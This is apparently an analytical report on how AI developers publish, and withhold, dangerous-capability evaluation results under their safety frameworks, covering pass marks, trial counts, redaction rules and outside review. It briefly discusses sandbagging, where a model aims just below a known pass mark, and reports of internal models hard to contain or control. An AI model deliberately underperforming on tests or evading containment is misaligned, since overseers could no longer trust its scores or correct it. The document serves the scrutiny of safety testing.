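On April 15, 2025, OpenAI replaced the Beta with a second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). This version uses Capabilities Reports in place of the scorecard, and OpenAI described them as "formerly known as the 'Preparedness Scorecard'". Each report contains the results of automated tests on a model, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. It goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs closer study. OpenAI chooses which parts of the report to publish in a system card.

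OpenAI kept only the high and critical levels. It explained that low and medium "were not operationally involved" in its work, and it was right that no decision had depended on them. The forum post on GPT-4o had already said that the medium thresholds "don't matter at all". But the lower levels were useful to readers, because a move from low to medium showed publicly that OpenAI's models were getting closer to the level at which the rules changed. In 2023 OpenAI had argued that grading risks in steps would help it get ahead of escalating threats.

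Version 2 also dropped the rating of a model's risk with safeguards in place. Under the Beta, OpenAI would get this rating by rerunning its capability tests with safeguards switched on, which version 2 calls a "flawed approach". The criticism is fair, because a determined user may still get a model to answer dangerous requests that it refused during a test. And limiting access to trusted customers, a safeguard the Beta allowed, reduces the risk without changing any test score.

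OpenAI now writes a Safeguards Report instead of rating a model's risk after safeguards. The report sets out how the harm could come about, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. OpenAI can release a model at the high level if it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This is probably a better way to assess safeguards, but it replaces a fixed limit, medium or below, with a judgment that outsiders can't easily compare across models.

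The list of categories also changed. In the table below, a "research category" is one that OpenAI studies without yet setting formal thresholds. OpenAI promised only to share summaries of its findings on these categories "where feasible".

| Row in the Beta scorecard | GPT-4o's rating, August 2024 | Treatment in version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Tracked |
| CBRN | Low (biological threats only) | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological a research category |
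| Persuasion | Medium | Outside the framework |
| Model autonomy | Low | Self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and self-replication research categories |
| Unknown unknowns | None | No rating |

OpenAI removed the persuasion category altogether. It was the only category in which GPT-4o had scored above low, and Axios noted at the time that OpenAI's more recent models had also reached medium. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its new criteria, which cover harms that are on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage and are also immediate or impossible to remedy. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at the company, told Axios that the framework was meant for catastrophic risks and was not all of OpenAI's safety work. The company said it would handle persuasion through its rules on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations,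 neither of which comes with a published rating.

Version 2 clearly commits OpenAI to telling the public something, which the Beta had left in doubt. For major deployments, OpenAI "will release" information on the scope of its tests, its evaluations in each tracked category and its reasons for deploying the model. If the model is beyond a high threshold, OpenAI will also describe the safeguards. The clause allows redactions and sets no deadline, although in its announcement OpenAI spoke of publishing with each release.

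The first card under these rules was OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, for two reasoning models. The Safety Advisory Group determined that neither model reached the high threshold in any of the three tracked categories. Readers can check that the card exists and covers all three categories, which they could not do when GPT-4o came out. But "below high" covers both harmless models and models just short of the threshold, so two successive models could get the same rating even if the second was far more dangerous. Readers would need the test scores and pass marks to tell them apart. Under Version 2, OpenAI sets pass marks for its automated tests in advance, which it calls "indicative thresholds", but it did not promise to publish them.

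## Evaluation results published in model and system cards

Readers need the underlying test results to check a risk rating. AI developers usually publish those results in a model card or system card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Anthropic promised to share results, OpenAI implied that it would by including them in its scorecard template, and Google DeepMind made no such promise in its framework. All three companies published some results, but even the most detailed cards left out figures that readers would need to check the conclusions.

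### What the companies promised to publish

In RSP 1.0, Anthropic promised to publish model cards for "significant new models", describing their capabilities, limitations, evaluations and intended uses. It also promised to share evaluation results "where possible" after deploying a model, either in the first model card or later if a delay served "a broad safety interest".

The first promise is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a released model has a card. Only the word "significant" is open to argument. But a company can describe an evaluation in a card without giving the result, and results come under the second promise, which is much harder to enforce. If Anthropic had published nothing about biological weapons a year after a release, it could have said it was still delaying for safety reasons, and it had not promised to tell anyone when it was using that exception.

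Version 2.0, from October 2024, is firmer. In it, Anthropic promised to release "key information" about the evaluation and deployment of its models, leaving out sensitive details. This would include summaries of two internal documents whenever it deployed a model. The Capability Report presents the test findings and the case that the model is far enough from each capability threshold. The Safeguards Report explains how the company has met the requirements for stronger protection. The summaries need not contain any scores.

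Anthropic added in a footnote that it would, where possible, describe the test results that would show a model was no longer safe under its existing protections. This comes close to a promise to publish pass marks, which neither OpenAI nor DeepMind had made.

Google DeepMind said in FSF 1.0 that each set of "early warning evaluations" would have a specific "pass" condition. A model that met the condition might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests, so a "pass" would be cause for concern. DeepMind did not state any of these conditions or promise to publish them.

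### What makes a result usable

A score of 19% on a hacking test means little by itself. To judge whether it supports the company's conclusion, a reader needs seven things:

1. the task, or what the model had to do;
2. the number of trials;
3. the elicitation, or how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance;
4. a baseline, such as the score of human experts, an older model or people using a search engine;
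5. the pass mark;
6. the score;
7. the conclusion the company drew.

Anthropic's autonomy test, in which one success in ten tries counted as a pass, shows why the number of tries matters. If a model succeeds on one try in ten on average, a test with ten tries would miss this ability about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and a test with five would miss it about 59% of the time. Readers therefore need to know the number of tries to judge how much confidence to place in a reported failure.

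Three documents from the period of the first frameworks show how much of this information companies shared. Anthropic published a model card for its Claude 3 models in March 2024, and OpenAI published the GPT-4o card that August. Google's technical report on its first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), predates DeepMind's framework but has a section on dangerous capabilities.

| Test | Reported result | Pass mark given | Main gap |
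|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, autonomy | Failed at least 3 of 5 tasks | Half the tasks | Trials and scores for each task |
| Claude 3 Opus, cyber | 30% on one task | 1 success in 5 in at least 2 of 6 classes, plus expert judgment | Scores in the other classes |
| Claude 3 Opus, biology | "Minor uplift" for users | Gain of more than 25% | Accuracy and number of participants |
| GPT-4o, autonomy | 0% over 100 trials | None | Split of trials between tasks |
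| GPT-4o, cyber | 19%, 0% and 1% at three levels of difficulty | None | Number of tasks at each level |
| GPT-4o, biology | 69% on practical questions | None | Human baseline for those questions |
| Gemini, autonomy | Not close to success on most tasks | None in the summary | Scores |

### Autonomy tests

RSP 1.0 defines the autonomy pass mark in two ways. The main text sets it at a "50% aggregate success rate" on five listed tasks, while the appendix requires a model to pass half the tasks. A model that completed three of the five tasks once each, in ten tries at each task, would reach the appendix's mark but not the main text's, because it would have succeeded in only 3 of its 50 tries, or 6%. Anthropic used the appendix's more cautious version for Claude 3.

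A model had to pass at least half of the five tasks, meaning three, to trigger the warning. Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in the family, failed at least three. This result is the easiest in the three documents to check for consistency, because the policy gives both the tasks and the pass mark. Anthropic also tested a version of Opus that refused fewer requests, so that safety training would not hide its capabilities.

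In one of two departures from its published procedure, Anthropic sometimes ran fewer than ten trials, for example when the model repeatedly failed to make "any meaningful progress". This is a sensible way to save effort, but Anthropic did not say how many trials it ran for each task, so readers have to trust its view of what counted as progress.

Anthropic also began with simplified versions of some tasks. A model that fails an easier task would presumably fail the full one too, so this shortcut works only when the model fails. Opus passed one of the simplified tasks, which was to build a fake copy of Anthropic's service that collected customers' access keys. Anthropic had removed the requirement to register a misspelled web address and run the copy there. It did not report how Opus did on the full version, but that result could not have changed the outcome, because three failures on other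 tasks were enough to keep Opus below the threshold.

OpenAI gave a more precise score for GPT-4o but no pass mark. It tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources, using tasks such as starting an open-source language model on a cloud account, and GPT-4o failed all 100 trials. A model with a true success rate of 3% would have only about a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row, so GPT-4o's true rate on that mix of tasks was probably below 3%.

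OpenAI's automated grader had wrongly passed a few of those attempts. In one, GPT-4o set up a web server that looked right but never got a language model to produce the answers. OpenAI found the error by reading the attempts. Scores taken straight from an automated grader, without that check, may be wrong.

GPT-4o's other autonomy scores are harder to interpret. It solved 95% of OpenAI's coding interview questions for researchers, but OpenAI counted a question as solved if any of 100 attempts succeeded. It fixed 19% of the software problems in SWE-Bench, a public test, on the first attempt, and it failed all ten trials of machine-learning engineering tasks from METR, the nonprofit evaluator. OpenAI gave no pass mark for any of these tests either.

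In *Gemini*, Google summarizes the results only in words, reporting that the agents were not "close to succeeding on most such tasks". They may have been close on a few, and readers would want to know which.

### Cyber tests

Claude 3 would cross Anthropic's threshold for hacking if it succeeded at least once in five attempts in two of six classes of expert problems, and if security researchers also thought its work showed a professional's intuition. Claude 3 Opus scored 30% on one task, finding a vulnerability in software. That is above one in five, but the expert advisers were not concerned, because the model had needed substantial hints and the test started with the attacker already at the difficult final step.

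The advisers may well have been right. But five attempts can't produce a score of 30%, so Anthropic must have run more attempts or averaged over several problems, and it did not say which. It also left out the scores for the other classes. Readers therefore can't tell whether Opus was well below the numerical part of the threshold or whether only the experts' opinion kept it from crossing.

OpenAI described its cyber test in more detail. GPT-4o attempted 172 problems from hacking competitions ten times each, with standard hacking software and up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. It solved 19% of the high-school problems, none of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones, which is at most two problems. Readers could use these figures to measure a later model's progress if OpenAI ran the same test on it.

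Google reported in *Gemini* that its models could solve some entry-level challenges but struggled with those that required longer exploration and planning. By July 2025, it had also published *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report on a later generation. That report said Gemini 2.5 Pro was significantly better than earlier Gemini models at assisting cyberattacks, though it had not reached any of DeepMind's critical capability levels. DeepMind was putting a response plan in place, with more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards. Under FSF 1.0, DeepMind would write such a plan when a model passed the early-warning tests, so Gemini 2.5 Pro had probably passed them.

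### Biology tests

Anthropic gave two thresholds for biology. Claude 3 would reach the first if non-experts answered questions relevant to biological weapons more than 25% more accurately with the model than with Google alone. It would reach the second if it scored 25% higher than Claude 2.1 on either of two question sets.

A 25% increase could be relative or in percentage points. If people using Google answered 40% of the questions correctly and people using the model answered 52%, accuracy would have risen by 30% in relative terms but by only 12 percentage points, and only the relative increase would trigger the warning. Anthropic did not specify which it meant. It reported the outcome only as what it believed was a "minor uplift", without giving either group's accuracy or the number of participants.

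Anthropic was more open about possible flaws in its tests. Opus did worse than the older Claude 2.1 on some experimental tests of biological design, and the company acknowledged that it might not have brought out the new model's full abilities.

OpenAI ran a similar study, randomly assigning experts and novices to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o that did not refuse dangerous questions. It charted the pass rates but did not report the number of participants. In a separate automated test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, GPT-4o scored 69% when OpenAI took the consensus of ten answers. OpenAI published no human score for comparison, which makes the result hard to interpret. It could be alarming if specialists score 50%, but less so if they score 95%.

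OpenAI later rated o1 medium for biological and chemical threats and released it, as *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) noted. GPT-4o's 69% did not show how close that model had come to a medium rating.

### Fixed pass marks and judgment

A fixed pass mark gives critics something definite to dispute. If a researcher had followed Anthropic's published instructions and got Claude 3 Opus to complete three of the five autonomy tasks, each at least once in ten tries, the model would have reached the warning level under Anthropic's own rule. RSP 1.0 committed Anthropic to stop offering a released model to new customers, and to check existing uses for serious risks, if the model turned out to be able to pass the tests. The experiment would have been difficult because outsiders had only the public model with its safety training.

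Anthropic also concluded that its tests showed "no indicators of catastrophic risk". No single experiment would refute this conclusion, so a critic would have to argue about what counts as an indicator and how much weight to give it.

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped requiring tests with pass marks set in advance. Its staff would instead make an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold. This required them to identify the most likely ways the model could cause harm, run tests that gave strong evidence it lacked the necessary skills, show that realistic attackers could not get better results from it, and forecast how scores might rise before the next round of testing. Anthropic argued that tests chosen in advance might miss new dangers or cause needless alarm. It also said that its most accurate tests changed too often for advance board approval to be practical.

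Anthropic's new rule is stricter in one respect. If the company can't show that a model is below a capability threshold, it has to act as though the model has crossed it. This shaped the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed the stronger ASL-3 protections, but it performed so much better than its predecessor on key tests that the company "could not rule out the need" for them and applied them as a precaution. Under a fixed cutoff score, a model that scored just below the cutoff might have been released with weaker protections.

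Outsiders can still criticize Anthropic's argument, for instance by pointing to a danger that the company overlooked, but they can no longer show that a model's score broke a published rule. By the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic had given up setting pass marks far ahead, writing that it could not give highly specific advance detail about which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

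### Late and missing cards

A card is most useful on the day of release, when customers are deciding whether to use the model and critics can still influence how the company sells it. Anthropic published the Claude 3.5 Sonnet addendum to its *Claude 3 Model Card* on the day the model came out in June 2024. OpenAI, as the previous section described, published the full ratings for GPT-4o 87 days after release. The outside assessments in the GPT-4o card, by METR and Apollo Research, began only after the text version was on sale.

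Two releases in the spring of 2025 drew complaints because they came without model or system cards. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25 but did not publish a model card until mid-April. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available, although people were already using it. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on April 14 without a system card. A spokesperson said that none would follow because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

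Neither company clearly broke a promise. DeepMind's framework did not require a card, and Google's White House pledge had no deadline. OpenAI announced version 2 of its framework the day after it released GPT-4.1, and promised in the announcement to publish findings with each "frontier model release". It had published a card for GPT-4o and advertised GPT-4.1 as the better model, but it alone decided which models were frontier models, so an outsider could not prove that it owed the missing card.

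A company can also publish its card on time but hold back part of the analysis. When it launched Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, Anthropic said it had prepared a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, and would publish it "shortly after the launch". Outsiders could easily notice this delay because Anthropic had announced it, but they would have had more trouble noticing the absence of a report they had never heard of.

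### Models that stay inside the company

Two early commitments, RSP 1.0 and the White House pledge, tied disclosure to release, so neither required a company to tell the public about a dangerous model that it trained and used only internally. This was a larger gap than publishing cards late.

Yet Anthropic recognized in the same policy that a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. It distinguished "deployment risks", which come from people using a model, from "containment risks", which come from merely having one, since a thief might steal it or it might escape during internal use. Anthropic promised to guard against both, but its promise to publish results took effect only once it deployed a model.

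A footnote in Version 2.0 covered models that Anthropic kept training or deployed in a limited way instead of releasing publicly. Anthropic would "likely" share the evaluation details for these models with part of the US government, but the public would not see them. Other disclosure proposals also left out unreleased models. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had long advocated risk assessment requirements for "commercially released models".

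By then the gap had become much more serious. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Six days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause may well make the public safer, but if Anthropic published results only when it released a model, outsiders would see no results for its strongest models during the pause.

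### Risk Reports

Anthropic partly closed this gap in February 2026, when it introduced Risk Reports in version 3.0 of its policy. It publishes these on a schedule and still publishes system cards with new models. The latest version of the policy requires a report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's situation as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication.

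A system card covers one model or model family, whereas a Risk Report covers all the models Anthropic has publicly deployed. It also covers any internal model that Anthropic determines could pose risks well beyond those of the models in earlier reports, because the model might act against the company's intentions in high-stakes settings or could automate research. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

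Anthropic has to present its evidence for each of these models, including test results, and explain how well its safeguards work. It then estimates the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. It also has to review any decision it has made since the last report to start using a covered model internally, and describe notable departures from the safeguards in that report. Risk Reports are supposed to explain how test scores relate to the danger, which readers of earlier system cards had to work out for themselves.

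Anthropic must publish an analysis between reports when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed in public. For an internal model, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of the two kinds above.

Outsiders can check whether Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports on schedule. The first appeared in February 2026, under a policy that took effect on February 24, and the second appeared within six months, on August 14. The second report's coverage date was July 15, 30 days before publication. But outsiders can't check whether Anthropic follows the 30-day rule for internal models, because the 30 days start when Anthropic privately concludes that a model is significantly riskier. Anthropic could take three months to reach that conclusion, publish 30 days later and still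 comply.

The August report shows how much more a company can disclose when it doesn't wait for a release. In it, Anthropic revealed Model 2, an unreleased system more capable than Claude Mythos 5, its most powerful public model. Under the promises of 2023, the public might never have learned that Model 2 existed. Anthropic's staff used both models "heavily" for work such as coding, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions that it trains and tests but doesn't intend to release.

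According to *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the report also contained scores on CoBench, a set of 449 real problems from Anthropic's research and development. Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an earlier model, Mythos Preview, scored 54.8%. Anthropic estimated that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%.

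These figures include several of the things a reader needs: the type of task, the number of problems, comparisons with earlier models, and a score that would signal real danger. But a reader who saw only one measure could misjudge how fast the models were improving. Mythos Preview beat Mythos 5 on CoBench, while Mythos 5 scored higher on Anthropic's version of a broader capability index. Model 2 led Mythos 5 by about 1.5 points on that index, with a wide margin of error.

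Anthropic also acknowledged that its most concrete task-based tests were "saturated", meaning that models now did too well on them for the tests to measure further improvement. This supports its case against fixed pass marks. If Anthropic had kept the five autonomy tasks from 2023, readers probably could not have used the results to tell its 2026 models apart.

Much of the rest is argument. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the section on models acting against the company's intentions consists largely of eight numbered claims, including that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. Subclaims support some of these, and a section on limitations lists ways the reasoning could fail. Critics can dispute a particular step in the argument, which was harder with the short conclusions of 2024. But phrases such as "somewhat unlikely"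 have no agreed numerical meaning, so even a serious incident might not disprove a claim that uses them.

Regular reports also make a company revisit its earlier conclusions in public, whereas a system card covers one release and its developer may never revisit it. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also downgraded a verdict from February after finding that its filters against biological weapons had been off for some contractors, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

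The blogger thezvi was initially skeptical of Risk Reports but changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he wrote that the company was revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose, though he approved only on the condition that it was not silently leaving out the worst of it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research center GovAI likewise found the reports valuable for transparency but noted that they "largely rely on self-reporting". METR has since reviewed parts of both reports, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's August review.

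The next Risk Report, the first since Anthropic paused general releases, is due by February 14, 2027. Readers will be able to see whether it arrives on time and whether it covers any internal models stronger than Model 2. If it covers none, they will not know whether Anthropic had no such models or had decided that the ones it had did not meet its criteria.

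## Grounds for withholding evaluation details

Every promise to publish test results came with an exception. Some secrecy is justified, such as when a complete account of a bioweapons test could help someone build a weapon. But most of the exceptions were worded so loosely that a company could also use them to hide a result that was merely embarrassing.

### Four reasons for silence

Some evaluation details would help an attacker. Researchers call such details information hazards, meaning true information that makes harm more likely as it spreads. In RSP 1.0, Anthropic planned to identify who might attempt which kinds of attack, their methods and targets, and how likely and damaging each attack would be, which would amount to a ranked list of attack plans. Anthropic withheld its first such work, on biology, and said it would share as much as was "useful and safe" with relevant parties, such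 as others facing similar deployment decisions.

Publishing a test can also spoil it. Language models learn from text on the internet, so a later model may be trained on the questions and answer them from memory. Anthropic took this risk with the five autonomy tasks in RSP 1.0. One task was to break into a web service, and the policy described the security flaw that the model had to find. If Anthropic discovered that a model had memorized a task, it would replace the task with a new one of similar difficulty.

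A company may also want to hide how it protects its models from theft, or it may have commercial reasons for withholding details. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of facts that are relevant to safety but commercially sensitive. Commercial secrecy mainly protects the company, so it needs a stronger justification when public safety is at stake.

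### What each exception allows

| Promise | Grounds for withholding | Who decides | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0 (2023) | Publication is not "possible" | Anthropic | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see the results, but the policy gives them no explicit power to order publication |
| White House 6 (2023) | Publication would not be "responsible" | The company | Nobody named |
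| OpenAI's Beta (2023) | Redactions in what staff see | OpenAI | The board, which sees the records |
| Seoul VII (2024) | Added risk, or disproportionate loss of commercial secrets | The company | Nobody named |
| RSP 3.4 (2026) | Law, intellectual property, public safety, privacy or other reasons | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve the report | Outside reviewers, if there is a review |

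Read literally, "where possible" would excuse almost no omissions, since a company can publish even the most dangerous document. Anthropic presumably meant "where reasonable", which could cover all four reasons for withholding details. Oddly, the clause allowed Anthropic to delay a result only if this served "a broad safety interest", but did not require a safety reason for leaving a result out permanently.

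The White House wording is narrower and gives companies little basis for withholding details for commercial reasons. It covers instructions for an attack, descriptions of security weaknesses, and arguably the contents of tests that might later detect a dangerous model. The exception is in tension with the same document's introduction, which describes publishing safety assessment results as part of a company's duty.

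The Seoul exception is ambiguous. In the text reproduced by AGORA, companies may withhold anything that would add to risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". If that qualifier applies only to commercial secrets, a company can withhold details whenever publishing them would increase risk even slightly. If it applies to both, the company has to weigh the added risk against the societal benefit of publishing. The second reading is more sensible, because almost any technical disclosure adds some tiny risk.

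OpenAI's Beta framework allowed OpenAI to redact the records it showed its own staff, but had no rule about what to withhold from the public. Version 2 allows redactions in what OpenAI publishes.

Under the first four texts in the table, the company decided for itself whether it was justified in withholding details. Outsiders could complain about an omission if they noticed it, but none of these texts required a company to say that it had left something out.

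### The argument from danger

The case for keeping a detail secret because it is dangerous depends on four premises:

1. The detail would make it easier for someone to cause serious harm.
2. That person could not easily find it elsewhere.
3. The added danger outweighs what readers lose by being unable to check the company's conclusion.
4. No summary, delay or confidential reader would preserve most of the benefit with much less danger.

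The case for withholding the questions and answers in a bioweapons test is strong. A question written by specialists shows which steps they think would stop an amateur, and a correct answer explains how to get past one of them. Although some of this material is in textbooks, Anthropic's threshold concerned help beyond what textbooks and search engines provide, so the most informative questions are those whose answers are hard to find, which also makes them the most dangerous to publish.

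When a company withholds its test questions, readers can't judge whether the test was too hard or covered the wrong skills. The company can reduce this problem by describing the general type of question, as OpenAI did when it reported that GPT-4o had answered questions on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting.

The same argument does not justify hiding everything else about the test.

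An attacker learns nothing about making a weapon from knowing that a 25% gain in accuracy triggers a warning. Anthropic published that threshold for Claude 3 but no scores, while OpenAI published a biology score for GPT-4o but no threshold. Since each company published the kind of number the other left out, it is hard to believe that either kind is too dangerous to publish.

A better objection is that the model might learn the pass mark. Some researchers worry about "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model that knew the pass mark could aim just below it. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a future model might conceal its abilities under some testing methods. Its August 2026 Risk Report listed as a limitation of its analysis that models might be more aware of being tested than the company believed. But this is a reason to publish the pass mark after the test instead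 of before. The company could give the pass mark to an outsider beforehand, so readers would know it hadn't changed it after seeing the score.

Withholding the number of trials is even harder to justify. If a model succeeded once in 100 attempts, disclosing that might encourage an attacker to keep trying, but a determined attacker would do so anyway. Readers need the number to judge whether a failure means anything. Disclosing the number of participants in a study of human users is just as harmless.

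In reporting on elicitation, a company should separate the kind and amount of effort from the methods. The exact prompts or training data that stopped a model from refusing dangerous requests could help someone who had stolen a similar model. It is much safer to publish the kind and amount of effort, as Anthropic did when it gave its budget for the autonomy tasks.

In October 2024, Anthropic also disclosed weak elicitation, admitting that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before answering. It had already recorded these gaps in an internal report. Readers learned from the admission that the scores might have been too low. It is difficult to see what an attacker could have gained from it, since both the technique and its benefits were widely known.

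Reporting the effort spent on an evaluation can sometimes reveal a commercial secret. If a company reported that it had spent $500,000 on elicitation and that this was 1% of the model's training cost, anyone could work out that training had cost $50 million. The company could avoid this by publishing only one of the two figures.

The case for withholding an evaluation result is strongest in the first few days after a company finds that a model has crossed a capability threshold. If testers find during training that a model could help people make weapons, announcing this before the company has secured the model would tell thieves what to steal. RSP 1.0 required Anthropic to lock down access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, as soon as Anthropic found during training that the model had passed the next safety level. Once a company has secured the weights, an announcement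 is much less dangerous.

Some danger remains, because would-be attackers learn from the news that the model is worth the trouble of getting past its safeguards. But Anthropic accepted a similar risk in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it could not rule out the need for stronger protections. The danger therefore supports a short delay with a fixed end, but RSP 1.0 set no limit on the length of a delay.

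### Two hard cases

Biology evaluations are difficult to report openly because even the name of the skill being tested can be a clue. If a company announced that it was testing whether models could help with a particular laboratory step, readers could infer that experts saw that step as a bottleneck. The company may therefore have good reason to describe the test only as "practical laboratory work", but this makes the test harder for other scientists to criticize.

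A developer can describe a threshold in detail without publishing the attacks it fears, as Anthropic does for one biological and chemical threshold in the July 2026 version of its policy. A model crosses this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes explain that "small" means something like hundreds and that the team might have millions of dollars. Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to a biological or chemical weapon and share this work with policymakers.

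Security safeguards pose a different problem, because details that help outsiders check that they work could also help thieves get around them. When Anthropic described its planned security controls in October 2024, it said that it was balancing transparency against the need to protect sensitive details. The list is still fairly specific, and includes requiring more than one person to authorize access to model weights, searching offices for surveillance devices, and planting fake weights to expose intruders.

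A thief who learns of the decoys will be warier of them, but will also have reason to doubt that a stolen file is real. Anthropic did not disclose the location of the decoys or the dates of the searches, which would help a thief far more. However, a list of controls doesn't show whether they work. To judge that, readers would need something like the results of a simulated break-in, which a company could publish after fixing any weaknesses the test revealed.

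The same reasoning applies to a safeguard that fails, such as the bioweapon filters that were off for some of Anthropic's contractors. That gap covered 133 million exchanges over 11 months, according to Constantin. Announcing a gap before it is closed would invite misuse. Once a company has closed it, disclosure may still be embarrassing, but the security reason for silence largely disappears.

### Anthropic's redaction rules

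Anthropic replaced "where possible" with more detailed rules for its Risk Reports. Since version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic has promised to "aim to minimize redactions" to the public version. Section 3.5 gives four reasons for removing material: complying with the law or a contract, and protecting intellectual property, public safety and people's privacy.

The listed reasons "include but are not limited to" those named, so Anthropic could add others, such as keeping a test usable. The intellectual property clause is also broad, covering trade secrets, training methods and "other confidential business information". An alarming test score might fit that description, since it could drive customers away. A narrower clause would let Anthropic withhold information that competitors could copy, but not information that only makes its product look bad.

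Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, added a more useful requirement that Anthropic disclose the existence of each redaction in a public Risk Report. The company also aims to give a brief reason for each, but warns that many will be "very high-level". Anthropic said its previous Risk Report already met this standard.

Suppose Anthropic tests a model's ability to help with a biological attack and gets a worrying score. Under the "where possible" wording, it could leave the test out of its model card, and readers might never learn that the test was run. If the score is in the internal Risk Report, Anthropic now has to show that it removed something, and it might give public safety as the reason. Readers still don't know the score, but they can ask about it and see whether the number of removals grows from one report to the next.

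The rule applies only to Risk Reports, not to the system cards that Anthropic publishes with new models. It also covers only what Anthropic removes from the internal report, so if staff never put a result in that report, there is no redaction to disclose.

The July update also reduced the number of employees guaranteed to see the full report. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would share the unredacted version with all staff who had regular security clearance. Version 3.4 requires it to share that version with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted one with the rest of the regular-clearance staff. Anthropic explained that some information was so sensitive that it needed to limit access within a growing company. This is a reasonable security measure, but it weakens a check on the public version, because the policy relies on employees who have read the full report to raise concerns if the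 public version leaves out too much.

### Who checks the redactions

In a full external review under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers also check the company's redactions. They assess whether they agree with the stated reasons for the redactions and whether the company has reasonably balanced its own interests against the public's. They also say whether any of the redacted material matters to their disagreements with the report. The reviewers' copy can omit only what Anthropic must remove to comply with the law or protect its legal rights.

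But Anthropic has to hold such a review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". Highly capable models are those that have crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust makes that judgment.

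Anthropic could therefore publish a heavily redacted report on a model that was dangerous in biology but could not automate AI research, and its policy would not automatically require a review. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request a review anyway. It can also ask for the review to be private, in which case the public might learn nothing from it.

### A trusted reader who can speak

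The obvious compromise is to give the full version to a trusted body. The think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) proposed something similar in *Responsible Scaling*, its critique of Anthropic's first framework, which urged companies to commit to outside scrutiny of both their evaluation methods and individual results by ASL-3 at the latest. The Seoul signatories also agreed that they should share fuller details with trusted actors "as appropriate", but their text does not provide for those actors to tell the public what they find.

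A company might be more careful if it knows that an expert will read its report, even in confidence, and a government might act on what it learns from the report. But if these readers cannot discuss the report publicly, the public gains no new evidence about whether the company's conclusion is right.

A reviewer who can speak publicly only with the company's permission is better than one who can't speak publicly at all, but the published reviews are still weak evidence. If a company commissions four reviews and blocks the two that are critical, the public sees only the two favourable ones and has no way of knowing about the others.

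METR's review of part of the August 2026 Risk Report was subject to this kind of veto. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could also have redacted any part of their review but redacted nothing, and that they changed no conclusions during its checks. They made minor changes in response to its feedback. This disclosure makes the review more credible, but readers can see Anthropic's restraint only in a case where it allowed publication. The reviewers also worked only from the internal report, so they could judge its reasoning but not check its figures against the original test records.

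Control over publication became a point of dispute that October, when Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) says that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues came out five days after the announcement, but they had agreed to it under the older terms.

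Reviewers can publish a conclusion without publishing all the confidential information behind it. In a full external review under Anthropic's policy, reviewers must keep details such as a model's size and cost confidential, but they can criticize the report and the company's conduct during the review. A reviewer on these terms could have checked Anthropic's 2024 statement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached the fourfold threshold for testing, and told the public whether it was true without revealing how much compute that model or the one it was compared with had used.

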